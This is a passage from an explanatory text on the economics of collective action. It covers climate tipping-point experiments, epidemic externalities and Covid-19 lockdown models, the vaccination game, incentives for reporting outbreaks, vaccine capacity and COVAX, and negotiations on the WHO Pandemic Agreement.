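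Even then, only two of the ten groups gave the 132 dollars that would have made them completely safe. Most of the others aimed for about 120, although reaching 132 would have taken 2 dollars more from each player. Groups gave 124 dollars, close to the equilibrium of about 125 that Hurlstone and colleagues calculate for self-interested players in the narrow range.

They conclude that a warning may have to locate the threshold to within some margin between 10 and 30 per cent. No such percentage is likely to hold in general. Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 140 to 160 chips was within 7 per cent of its midpoint, yet every group failed. The precision needed depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of preventing it, and nobody has measured that ratio for a real tipping point. For the polar ice sheets, one widely cited estimate puts the threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million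 of carbon dioxide, and the concentration is already above 350.

Warnings can also fail to appear before a real threshold, or appear when there is none. And a system slows down only near the threshold, when little time is left and rapid action is expensive. If delay doubled the price of protection in the example to 2 billion dollars a unit, each country's share of the 100 units would cost 20 billion, more than the 15 billion it would lose in the catastrophe. The countries would then rationally let the catastrophe happen even though they knew exactly where the threshold was.

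In the 2013 article, Barrett jokes that the world could solve the problem with a doomsday machine that triggered a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases. The logic is the same as in Zeckhauser's example of a river that might be safer if it became dangerous abruptly.

### Other thresholds

Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, extends the argument to drug resistance, nuclear arms control and the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. He argues that countries coordinate very well but are very bad at enforcing agreements. They could enforce them better by giving up some sovereignty, but in the past they have been willing to do so only after a catastrophe.

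The millennium bug is Barrett's example of a known threshold with unknown damage. Everyone knew the date, organisations repaired their computers and little went wrong. Barrett admits that this fits his theory equally well whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the fears were exaggerated. It is also an easy case because a bank that repaired its own computers got much of the benefit itself, so it had a motive to act even if others didn't. The known threshold was also a deadline rather than an amount of effort that the world had to supply collectively.

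Antibiotic resistance fits the model more closely. Bacteria that resist a drug often grow less well than ordinary strains when the drug is absent. If doctors prescribe it rarely, the ordinary strains outcompete them, but above some critical level of use the resistant strains take over. Debris in orbit has a similar tipping point, beyond which each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions until satellites can no longer use the orbit. In both cases the critical level is hard to know in advance. By Barrett's reasoning, countries then face a prisoner's dilemma unless the loss to each is very large.

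Fisheries can crash without warning even when managers are watching for signs. Many species have a minimum population below which they cannot recover, and governments regularly negotiate quotas to keep stocks above it. But nobody can count the fish directly, so managers track how much each boat catches. Barrett and Dannenberg note that this catch may not fall as a crash approaches, because fishing technology improves and some species gather in shoals that remain easy to find even as their numbers fall.

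## Infection and vaccination as choices that affect others

Epidemics have a threshold too. An outbreak grows while each case leads to more than one new case, and shrinks once each leads to fewer than one. People can help push an outbreak below this threshold by going out less or getting vaccinated, but part of the benefit goes to strangers they would otherwise have infected.

### Adding choice to an epidemic model

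William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the standard model of epidemics in 1927. It divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and so has the name SIR. If S and I are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected, then:

New infections = β × S × I

Here β measures how easily the disease spreads. If infected people recover or die at a rate γ, the first case leads to R₀ = β/γ others, and each later case to R₀ × S, where S is the share of people still susceptible. When R₀ is 1.45, infections start to fall once about 31 per cent of people have had the disease. People who are ill at that point go on infecting others, and in one version of the model with this R₀, 60 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease. Slowing an epidemic can reduce these later infections, and so save lives even if no vaccine ever arrives.

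The original model treats behaviour as fixed. *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic* (Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer, 2020) adds a variable A for how much people go out, with 1 as the normal level. Infection requires two people to be out at once, so new infections become β × A² × S × I. If everyone goes out 30 per cent less, new infections roughly halve, since 0.7² is 0.49.

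In a hypothetical example of the externality, a trip to the shops is worth 30 dollars to a shopper who doesn't know whether she is infected. The trip carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching a disease that she would pay 50,000 dollars to avoid, so the risk costs her 25 dollars and she goes. But every infection in the shop involves one person who catches the disease and another who passes it on. If she is as likely to be infected as everyone else there, she also has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of infecting somebody, which costs another 25 dollars. The full cost of the trip is therefore 50 dollars, which is more than the 30 dollars it is worth to her.

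The same doubling appears in the equations of Farboodi and colleagues, where the planner's condition for the best level of activity contains a factor of 2 that the individual's condition lacks. The planner also counts the people whom each new patient goes on to infect. In a more recent model, *Economics and Epidemics* (2026), people have needs of varying urgency, and those still susceptible weigh each outing against the risk of infection, while those who have recovered can go out without fear.

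### Two estimates for Covid-19

Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt (2020), in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, assume that people know whether they are infected. At the start of the epidemic, a sixth of infections come from shopping, a sixth from work and two thirds from other contact. In the model, the disease kills 0.5 per cent of those who catch it, and a life is worth 9.3 million dollars. Susceptible people cut their spending and working hours as infections rise, to avoid infection. Infected people have no such reason to cut back, which is the main source of the externality.

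In the simplest version of the model, infections peak in week 33, when 5.3 per cent of the population is ill. Closing shops and restaurants is represented by a tax on consumption, which reduces contact between people and which the government returns equally to everyone. The best tax starts at 4.5 per cent, rises to 72 per cent in week 37 and then falls. Stopping the outbreak at once would be pointless without a vaccine, because infections would return as soon as the government relaxed its restrictions.

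In the fuller version of the model, crowded hospitals raise the death rate, and a vaccine and a treatment may each arrive, after a year on average. Delaying infections is therefore worthwhile, so the best tax starts at 43 per cent. If the government abandons the tax after 12 weeks, consumption jumps by about 17 per cent, but infections surge, a second recession follows and more people die overall.

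Farboodi and colleagues assume instead that people cannot tell whether they are infected until they have recovered. Infected people therefore still take care for their own sake, which also protects others. A perfect cure might arrive at any time, so everyone has a reason to put off getting ill. Left to themselves, people reduce their social activity by 40 per cent over four weeks, but only after the risk becomes noticeable. A planner would make a similar cut immediately and keep restrictions for years or until a cure arrives.

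The table compares results for the United States. Death tolls from Eichenbaum and colleagues cover the whole epidemic, assuming no vaccine or treatment becomes available. Some are converted from population shares, using a population of 330 million.

| | Behaviour unchanged | Individual choice | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichenbaum and colleagues, simple version: deaths | 1 million | 890,000 | about 690,000 |
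| Fall in consumption, first year | 0.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Eichenbaum and colleagues, fuller version: deaths | – | about 1.3 million | about 860,000 |
| Fall in consumption, first year | – | 7% | 22% |
| Farboodi and colleagues: deaths by 1 July 2020 | 1,925,000 | 564,000 | 5,500 |
| Expected cost per person, including later deaths | – | $12,700 | $8,100 |

The figure of 5,500 deaths makes the optimal policy look better than it is, because the count stops in July 2020 and the policy works by postponing infections in the hope of a cure. The costs per person are a better guide because they include later deaths. They imply a deadweight loss of 4,600 dollars per person, or about 1.5 trillion dollars for the country. Illness and death account for nearly 90 per cent of the cost under individual choice, while years of reduced social life account for a much larger share under the optimal policy.

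### How much people prevent by themselves

Forecasts made early in an epidemic often assume that nobody changes their behaviour. That assumption is a poor baseline for measuring a coordination failure, because people who protect themselves already prevent part of the harm. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, the optimal policy would have saved about 1.92 million lives by July 2020 compared with unchanged behaviour, but only about 560,000 compared with individual choice, so using the wrong baseline would overstate the failure more than threefold. In the simple version of Eichenbaum and colleagues' model, it would overstate the failure by about half.

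The two models give different estimates of how much voluntary caution achieves, partly because they differ in which activities people can reduce. In Eichenbaum and colleagues' model, people can cut only their shopping and work, which cause a third of infections at the start. If these caused two thirds, the model would predict about 720,000 deaths under individual choice instead of 890,000. Farboodi and colleagues let people reduce every kind of social activity, and their count also leaves out deaths that caution postponed until after July.

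Mobile phone data suggest that voluntary caution was strong. Farboodi and colleagues report that in the week after the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, visits to shops and places of recreation fell by 34 percentage points and workplace attendance fell by 29, although hardly anyone was yet under a stay-at-home order. The next week, such orders spread to half the country, but both measures fell by only another 10 points. Activity also dropped in Stockholm, where the government imposed few restrictions, though less than in Oslo and Copenhagen, which locked down. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, whom Farboodi and colleagues cite, attributed only 7 points of a 60-point fall in American activity to stay-at-home orders.

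Governments could still have mattered despite these figures, because people learned about the danger partly from official warnings, including the declaration of an emergency, and closures may have prevented infections without much affecting the average number of trips. The externality also remains, since people who are cautious out of fear for themselves will still take too many risks with others. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, caution settles at a level where each case leads to about one more, because people go out more when infections fall and stay in when they rise. The planner would also keep the number of new infections per case close to one after the peak, but with fewer people infected.

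Voluntary caution does not always deepen a recession. Bayraktar, Cohen and Nellis (2020), in *A Macroeconomic SIR Model for COVID-19*, represent it as a lower transmission rate and find that it reduces both deaths and lost output. Krueger, Uhlig and Xie (2022) let people switch between types of consumption with different infection risks, and fit their model to Swedish data. Switching reduces the severity of both the health crisis and the recession, but may still leave unnecessary deaths and too large a fall in activity. If so, better coordination would reduce both, whereas in Eichenbaum and colleagues' model it saves lives by making the recession worse.

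### The vaccination game

*Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) studies what happens when parents consider only their own child when deciding whether to vaccinate. Once enough other people are immune, even a slight risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk of infection, so self-interest might prevent a country from eliminating the disease.

Suppose a childhood disease has an R₀ of 5 and the vaccine protects fully. Coverage of 80 per cent (1 − 1/R₀, as for smallpox and polio) stops the disease from spreading. (If the vaccine worked for only nine children in ten, coverage would have to reach 89 per cent.) Below 80 per cent, the disease keeps circulating, and in the long run about 80 of every 100 children become immune through vaccination or infection, while the other 20 have neither. If 60 are vaccinated, 20 of the other 40 catch the disease, so an unvaccinated child has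 a 50 per cent chance of infection. If 75 are vaccinated, only 5 of the other 25 catch it, so the chance falls to 20 per cent, and it reaches zero when 80 are vaccinated.

Let r be the harm from the vaccine divided by the harm from the disease, as parents see them. Parents vaccinate until an unvaccinated child's chance of infection falls to r, which happens when:

Coverage = 1 − 1/(R₀ × (1 − r))

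If parents think the vaccine does a tenth as much harm as the disease, coverage stops at about 78 per cent. For every 100 children, the vaccine then does as much harm as 7.8 cases of the disease, and another 2.2 children catch the disease, for a total of 10. At 80 per cent coverage, no children would catch the disease and the total would be 8. The deadweight loss is therefore equivalent to two cases per 100 children. If parents think the vaccine does half as much harm as the disease, coverage stops at 60 per cent and the loss rises to the equivalent of ten cases.

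When r is tiny, self-interest leads to almost enough vaccination to eliminate the disease. If r is one in a thousand, coverage reaches 79.98 per cent, and the disease would persist but hardly any child would catch it. Free-riding in this model therefore better explains why the last few cases are hard to prevent than why uptake is low for a vaccine that parents consider safe.

This game resembles chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma, because a parent does best to vaccinate when nobody else does and not to when almost everybody does. The review *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* points out that vaccination can become a coordination game or a public good with a threshold under other conditions.

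The incentives are also different when the disease is not circulating. People can wait to see whether terrorists release smallpox before seeking a vaccine, which makes an early dose less attractive. In an earlier study, Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) found that voluntary smallpox vaccination was unlikely to reach the best level for the group, and that the shortfall would substantially increase expected deaths after an attack.

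Bauch and Earn conclude that vaccine scares tend to cause larger falls in uptake for more contagious diseases, such as measles and whooping cough. The formula above gives this result when a scare convinces parents that the vaccine is worse than the disease. Uptake then falls to zero, and the fall is larger for a more contagious disease because its coverage starts higher. For milder scares the formula gives the opposite result. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers coverage by 18 percentage points when R₀ is 5, but by only 6 when it is 15. Bauch and Earn also find that coverage is relatively hard to restore after a scare, even if parents come to see the vaccine as much safer.

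### Altruism, imitation and misinformation

Real parents may care about other people's children, and in this example a little concern can be enough to make them vaccinate. Each extra vaccination prevents one case in the long run, because the number of children who escape both vaccination and infection stays at 20. When coverage is just below 80 per cent, the prevented case would almost certainly have been in someone else's child. A parent who thinks the vaccine is a tenth as harmful as the disease will still vaccinate if another child's illness matters to them at least a tenth as much as their own child's.

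In 2013, Israel asked parents to give an oral polio vaccine to children who already had protection from an injected one. The extra dose mainly protected other people, and most eligible children received it. In *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel*, Wells, Huppert and colleagues (2020) study the role of altruism in this kind of decision.

Altruism may be less dependable when an epidemic is at its worst. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people said they were less willing to cooperate when Covid-19 was more common, although those who felt they shared a fate with others remained more willing to help. The study measured self-reported attitudes, so it does not show how many infections these people prevented. Farboodi and colleagues attribute the gap between the 564,000 predicted deaths and the 129,000 that occurred by July 2020 to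 altruism and compulsory measures together, and their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The review *Optimal governance and implementation of vaccination programmes to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* describes models in which people learn from their own experience or imitate others instead of calculating the best choice. Someone who sees unvaccinated neighbours staying healthy may skip the vaccine too, and may be slow to change course when an outbreak begins. The shortfall in vaccination then depends on how quickly people change their habits as well as on their incentives.

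Misinformation can reduce vaccination because parents respond to the harm they believe a vaccine does. Suppose the true value of r is one in a thousand, but parents believe it is one half. Coverage falls from nearly 80 per cent to 60, and almost all of that shortfall comes from the mistake. Paying parents to vaccinate might raise coverage, but correcting their belief would address the cause. Low uptake is therefore weak evidence of free-riding unless researchers also know what people believe.

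### When neighbouring governments choose different rules

Governments face a similar externality when they restrict contact, since the benefits cross borders. *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* (Holtz, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measured part of this effect in 2,502 American counties between 1 March and 18 April 2020. It compared movements recorded by millions of phones as different places introduced stay-at-home orders.

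A county's own order reduced the number of places its residents visited by about 4 per cent, and by another 2.3 percentage points if half of the places connected to it by travel had orders too. Travel from a county with an order to one without rose by about half a per cent, while travel between two counties with orders fell by about the same amount.

The influence of other states' orders was larger once Holtz and colleagues included Facebook friendships as well as travel. If all the states connected to a given state issued orders, its residents visited 13 per cent fewer places. Orders in only 36 per cent of those states had as much effect as the state's own order. Some of the links were between distant places. Florida, for example, responded most to New York.

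Holtz and colleagues then put these estimates into a game in which each state wants a certain reduction in movement but finds stricter rules more burdensome. States that choose separately rely on one another's restrictions, and a stricter state may have to compensate for a laxer neighbour. When spillovers are as large as those in the data and the rules are a heavy burden, the states' combined well-being can be up to 69 per cent lower than if a single planner set the rules for all of them. When either the spillovers or the burden is small, coordination improves well-being little.

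The 69 per cent figure is the top of a range and depends on assumed goals and costs. The study measured movement, not infections, so the figure does not mean that coordination would have prevented 69 per cent of deaths. Holtz and colleagues also did not control for local deaths or hospital admissions, so some of the apparent influence of other states' orders may reflect fear spreading across the country.

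They also estimate that a 3 per cent fall in visits by people's contacts in other counties led people to cut their own visits by 5.6 per cent. This is hard to take literally, because if every county responded this strongly to all the others, a small initial change would keep growing. The evidence that behaviour spreads is more convincing than the exact size of the effect.

National borders posed the same difficulty. *COVID-19-related global health governance and population health priorities for health equity*, a 2023 review, describes how Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland adopted different measures even though many people cross the border for work and health care. It does not estimate how many infections resulted.

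### The cost of restrictions

The planners in these models weigh the economic cost of a lockdown against the lives it saves, but they may underestimate that cost. Eichenbaum and colleagues count time off work as a benefit. In their formula, a 22 per cent fall in everyone's consumption and working hours is only as bad as losing about 5 per cent of consumption while working as usual. People who have lost their jobs may not value the time off that much.

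In the fuller version, optimal policy reduces first-year consumption by an extra 15 percentage points and saves about 460,000 lives. If the free time is worth nothing, that costs around 6 million dollars per life in the first year alone, at the model's average income of 58,000 dollars. This is below the 9.3 million dollars at which Eichenbaum and colleagues value a life, but losses in later years would narrow the gap. The researchers also leave out bankruptcies and assume that everyone is alike before the epidemic, although Covid-19 mainly killed old people while closures deprived many younger people of jobs or schooling.

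The best lockdown can be milder when the model accounts for voluntary caution. Chakrabarti, Krasikov and Lamba (2022) find that when both deaths and GDP matter, the best policy is a moderate but prolonged lockdown. The government keeps part of the economy running, and people's own caution offsets some of the extra risk.

Much of the harm comes from not knowing who is infected. Eichenbaum and colleagues also consider a planner who can identify infected people and keep them away from work until they recover. Everyone else can then work safely, there is no serious recession and very few people die. This would require fast, widespread testing, and infected people would have to obey. Farboodi and colleagues noted in July 2020, months into the outbreak, that such targeted measures still seemed unavailable or dysfunctional.

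## Pandemic preparedness between countries

Governments have to build laboratories and vaccine factories before they know whether a pandemic is coming. This preparedness is partly a global public good, but a dose of vaccine is not, since two people cannot use the same one. Countries therefore compete for doses in an emergency, even though all would gain from more factories.

### What extra vaccine capacity is worth

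Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated the value of the capacity to make and administer one more course of vaccine a year. They assumed that Covid-19 was costing the world 1 trillion dollars a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to account for the damage to health and education as well. The table shows the benefit over two years of different amounts of capacity, with half available from January 2021 and half from April.

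| Capacity (billion courses a year) | Global benefit (trillion dollars) | Months to vaccinate 70% of rich countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 66 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 11.5 | 23 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 9 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Castillo and colleagues assumed that capacity for 3 billion courses was already in place, which makes the average course worth 5,800 dollars. Each further billion adds less than the one before, so the average is a poor guide to whether to build more. They estimated that capacity for another billion courses would be worth 989 billion dollars if it were ready by April 2021 and 576 billion if it were ready by July. Each extra course would therefore be worth 576 to 989 dollars, while producers were being paid 6 to 40 dollars per course. Counting only lost output halves the estimate, but an extra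 course would still be worth at least seven times the highest price.

The deadweight loss comes from the factories that nobody builds at the low price. The low price itself is not a loss, because buyers keep whatever producers don't receive. If the extra billion courses had cost 40 dollars each, the loss from not having them ready by July would have been about 536 billion dollars. Castillo and colleagues admit that July was an ambitious target.

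Producers cannot capture this value because political pressure keeps prices down during a pandemic and contracts often pay the same whenever the doses arrive. Suppose a firm has an order for 100 million courses at 20 dollars each, and a factory that can make them in a year costs 300 million. A second factory would halve the time but cost another 300 million and add nothing to the firm's revenue of 2 billion. The public would gain about 58 billion from the second factory, at 576 dollars a course. Firms also normally wait until regulators approve a vaccine before building on a commercial scale, since most candidates fail. This delays large-scale vaccination by at least six months.

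An advance purchase commitment, in which a government agrees before trials are complete to buy a vaccine, gives firms a reason to build capacity sooner. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), Alex Tabarrok, one of Castillo's co-authors, says that these commitments were worth 2.4 trillion dollars if they raised capacity from 2 to 3 billion courses. Governments had spent perhaps 20 billion dollars on vaccines by then. The benefit is the difference between two rows of the table, but the capacity firms would have built without the commitments is a guess.

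Castillo and colleagues recommend that governments pay for capacity instead of doses. Ordering doses may only push other countries back in the queue, whereas paying for a new factory shortens the wait for everyone. Paying up front can also be cheaper. Suppose two firms each need to spend 100 million dollars on a factory, and one has a 50 per cent chance of success and the other 25 per cent. If the government pays only for success, it has to offer 400 million to attract the second firm. If it cannot tell the firms apart, it has to offer both that amount, at an expected cost of 300 million. Paying for both factories up front would cost 200 million.

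### Preparing before the next pandemic

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) estimates that future pandemics will cost the world 17.8 trillion dollars in present value, equivalent to 712 billion a year. Deaths account for 73 per cent of this, and lost output and schooling for the rest. The paper puts the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1 per cent a year.

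They propose spending 60 billion dollars upfront and 5 billion a year after that on factories and supplies. Together with whatever capacity firms could add during the emergency, this would be enough to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited. The planned capacity is 24 billion courses a year, far more than the world's population, because vaccinating people quickly requires spare factories, and some would be set up for vaccines that turn out not to work.

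The table gives expected present values in billions of dollars, counting only the next pandemic at least half as severe as Covid-19.

| | Wait for the pandemic | Prepare in advance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided by vaccination | 246 | 785 | 539 |
| Cost | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Net benefit | 231 | 735 | 504 |

The 504 billion dollars is the deadweight loss from waiting, if this programme is taken as the planner's choice. It is less than 3 per cent of the 17.8 trillion, most of which is damage that the programme would not prevent. Glennerster and colleagues expect the next severe pandemic alone to cause losses of 8.4 trillion, of which about 7.6 trillion would remain with the programme in place. Other measures, such as better treatments, might reduce the remaining loss, but better cooperation on vaccines could not prevent all of it.

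The true deadweight loss is probably larger than 504 billion. Spending 113 billion at the start would raise the net gain to 705 billion, although costs might rise faster than modeled. Halving the frequency of pandemics lowers the gain from 504 to 293 billion, but investing early remains better than waiting unless pandemics are 20 times rarer. The cost figures are less certain because they come partly from news reports and industry interviews.

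A country can gain a lot by preparing alone. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, from a programme for its own population, and that Brazil would gain $15 billion, or $70 per person.

On these figures, the United States would benefit even if it paid for the global programme alone. A programme covering its own population would spare it roughly 62 billion in damage, and the global programme has an expected cost of 50 billion. The 50 billion figure assumes that factory owners recover 70 per cent of the cost by renting out capacity between pandemics. Without that income, the global programme would cost about 150 billion, which is more than the United States would gain but still much less than the world would gain.

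Countries can still free-ride on each other's preparation. A country that prepares competes less for scarce factories once the pandemic starts, and it can make vaccines for other countries after serving its own people. Each country therefore has less reason to prepare if others already have. But if no country has prepared, competition for factories will be fierce, so each has a strong reason to go first. The situation resembles chicken more than a prisoner's dilemma, and Glennerster and colleagues note that every country doing nothing is not an equilibrium.

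### Why a government might hide an outbreak

Factories are of little use against a disease until somebody reports it. In November 2002, health officials in the Chinese province of Guangdong told the national ministry about unusual cases of pneumonia, later named SARS. China didn't inform WHO until February 2003. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, who carried the disease to several countries.

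Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, model the decision as a game between a country with an outbreak, its trading partners and WHO. If the country reports, WHO helps to contain the disease, but trading partners may restrict trade and travel. If it stays silent, it gets neither the help nor the restrictions. It therefore reports only if:

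Cost of restrictions ≤ fall in the chance of an epidemic × damage to the country

Suppose that an epidemic would cost the country 10 billion dollars and the rest of the world 40 billion, and that WHO's help would lower its probability from 30 to 10 per cent. Reporting is worth 2 billion to the country and 8 billion to everyone else. If the resulting restrictions would cost the country 3 billion, it stays silent. Even if they also cost its partners 3 billion and did nothing to stop the disease, the world would be 4 billion better off if the country reported.

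The partners would gain from promising to keep restrictions mild, but they can't make the promise binding. Once a country reports an outbreak, each partner closes its border as far as suits its own interests and ignores the cost to that country. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, describes this as a collective action problem that leaves every state less secure. Fearon identified the same commitment problem as a cause of some wars. WHO can't solve the problem by threatening to withhold help from countries that report late, because it would still want to contain the disease.

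Governments have good reason to fear these losses. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. Malani and Laxminarayan estimated that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic itself cost it in health and productivity. In November 2021, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days of South African scientists reporting the Omicron variant of Covid-19. Businesses can impose such costs too. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* found that the travel industry's own decisions contributed significantly to the loss of travel during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16.

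In Malani and Laxminarayan's (2011) model, from *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, restrictions can encourage reporting if partners impose them on countries they merely suspect of having an outbreak. A country that doesn't report then faces restrictions anyway, so it has less to lose by reporting. Better tests may discourage reporting, because a positive result becomes more convincing and so brings harsher restrictions, while partners worry less about countries that report nothing.

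The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from meningitis reporting in Africa. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, at $55 a dose, and reportedly focused on travellers from countries known to have the disease. In 1996, WHO began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks above a certain size. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 African countries before and after each change.

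Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rules and rose by about 6 points a year once countries could get vaccine by reporting cases. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a comparison, the rise was just as large, but the fall shrank to 3.4 points and was only weakly significant.

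The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. This fits the theory, since a country that regularly has meningitis would not be believed if it reported none. WHO also standardised its reporting methods around 1996, which may explain part of the rise. However, that should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that such data cannot prove cause and effect.

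Weak surveillance also delays reports, since a government can't report an outbreak it hasn't found. *Concealing Disease* examines how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and finds evidence that unwillingness to report also contributes to delays. More laboratories would therefore solve only part of the problem.

After SARS, governments changed the International Health Regulations, the treaty on disease outbreaks, so that WHO could publish information without waiting for the affected state to confirm it. Ge (2022) finds that states that might previously have stayed silent now disclose outbreaks more often. The rule makes concealment less valuable because a government cannot avoid restrictions by hiding an outbreak that it expects WHO to reveal.

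### Hoarding, export bans and COVAX

Once a vaccine exists, countries have to decide who gets the first doses. Castillo and colleagues estimated that vaccinating the 13 per cent of people at highest risk from Covid-19 would prevent about 40 per cent of the harm, and that vaccinating half the population would prevent about 82 per cent. Suppose one of two identical countries has enough vaccine for half its people. If it keeps every dose, it avoids about 82 per cent of its harm and the other country avoids none. If it shares the doses equally, each country vaccinates a quarter of its people and avoids about 53 per cent. Sharing prevents about 30 per cent more harm in total, but the country that has the vaccine does better by keeping it.

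Hoarding therefore causes a deadweight loss, but sharing is not a Pareto improvement unless the other country can pay for it. If the countries do not yet know which of them will have the vaccine and each has an even chance, both would agree to share, because sharing prevents 53 per cent of each country's expected harm and hoarding prevents 41 per cent. However, the country that gets the vaccine will later want to break the agreement.

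WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, launched COVAX in 2020, partly to try to make this agreement in time. COVAX would invest in many candidate vaccines and distribute those that worked. Rich countries could buy through it as insurance against backing the wrong vaccine, while donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of the population in each participating country.

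Most rich countries also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often for several vaccines. Castillo and colleagues projected from those deals that vaccinating 70 per cent of the world would take 23 months, twice as long as in rich countries. Some governments restricted vaccine exports. The European Union began requiring permission for exports in January 2021, and in March Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia. India held back exports for most of that year after a devastating wave of infections. This hurt COVAX badly because the Serum Institute of India was its main supplier.

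COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, when it should already have delivered 2 billion. It closed at the end of 2023 after supplying nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies. Gavi estimated that it had prevented 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones, but much of the vaccine would have done more good in early 2021. By June 2022, only 13 per cent of people in low-income countries had completed a first course. Shortage was no longer the main reason by then, since manufacturers were already facing a possible glut.

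Glennerster and colleagues note that COVAX initially distributed vaccine regardless of how many cases or deaths a country had. An agreement that sent more doses to the worst-hit places would provide better insurance, although governments might worry that it rewarded countries for failing to control the disease. More capacity would also make the conflict less severe. In the table of vaccine capacity above, raising capacity from 3 to 5 billion courses saves rich countries 4 months and the world almost 9 months.

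### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but at the end of 2026 it did not yet bind any country. Countries had left the hardest question, how to share dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them, for a later annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

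Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly. Their two-week session in November ended without a final text. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, lists three more rounds between January and March.

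Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to about 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute it by risk and need (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026). The table shows how this and other provisions could change incentives.

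| Provision | Incentive it could change | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to vaccines in return for samples and data | Countries without vaccine makers gain from sharing | A country gets doses by need, whether or not it was the one that reported |
| Contracts reserving 20% of production | Rich buyers can no longer reserve everything | The government where the factory is located could still block exports |
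| More production in poorer regions | Fewer countries depend on a neighbour's exports | Small factories may be expensive to keep ready |
| Funding for surveillance | Countries can afford to look for outbreaks | It doesn't reduce the cost of reporting one |

The first provision responds to a dispute in which Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu because it expected companies abroad to use them for vaccines it couldn't afford. Countries agreed on a separate sharing system for influenza in 2011. But under the annex, a country that shares early would still have to fear travel bans and might receive no more than one that waits. The meningitis programme, by contrast, gave vaccine directly to the countries that reported outbreaks.

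The reserved 20 per cent is meant to settle how doses are divided before anyone knows who will have the vaccine. It does little to increase manufacturing capacity, and selling part of the output cheaply could slightly weaken a firm's incentive to build more, unless governments pay for the factories.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the September talks covered the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential and the laboratories and genetic databases that would take part. The databases matter because anyone can use openly published data without contributing in return. Requiring users to register would make free-riding harder but might slow research in an emergency. In November, Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) reported that rich and developing countries still disagreed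 about how the PABS system should work.

Funding is far below the estimated need. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness required another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, set up that year to help poorer countries, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. The WHO Pandemic Agreement encourages countries to provide more but does not set how much each must contribute, so each can still leave the cost to others.

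The most important country outside the agreement is the United States, which says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. It also rejected the 2024 changes to the International Health Regulations. American firms could still sign contracts with WHO to supply doses, but the agreement would not oblige their government to let those doses leave the country. The United States would still benefit from any outbreak that other countries contained.

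Glennerster and colleagues point out that a country is more likely to join an agreement if it believes the agreement would otherwise collapse, because it could not then free-ride on the other members. WHO's members have chosen to continue without the United States. That may be sensible, since a partial agreement is better than none, but it removes this reason for the United States to return.

### Is domestic politics the larger problem?

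As with Shulman and Thornley's wider package of American measures, free-riding alone cannot explain why the United States would pass up a gain of 61 billion dollars. Glennerster and colleagues reported that firms were already closing or converting vaccine capacity as demand for Covid-19 vaccine fell. In August 2025 the American health department began ending 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, probably the quickest type to adapt to a new virus. Officials said these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, so they were disputing the vaccines' value, not trying to leave the cost to other countries.

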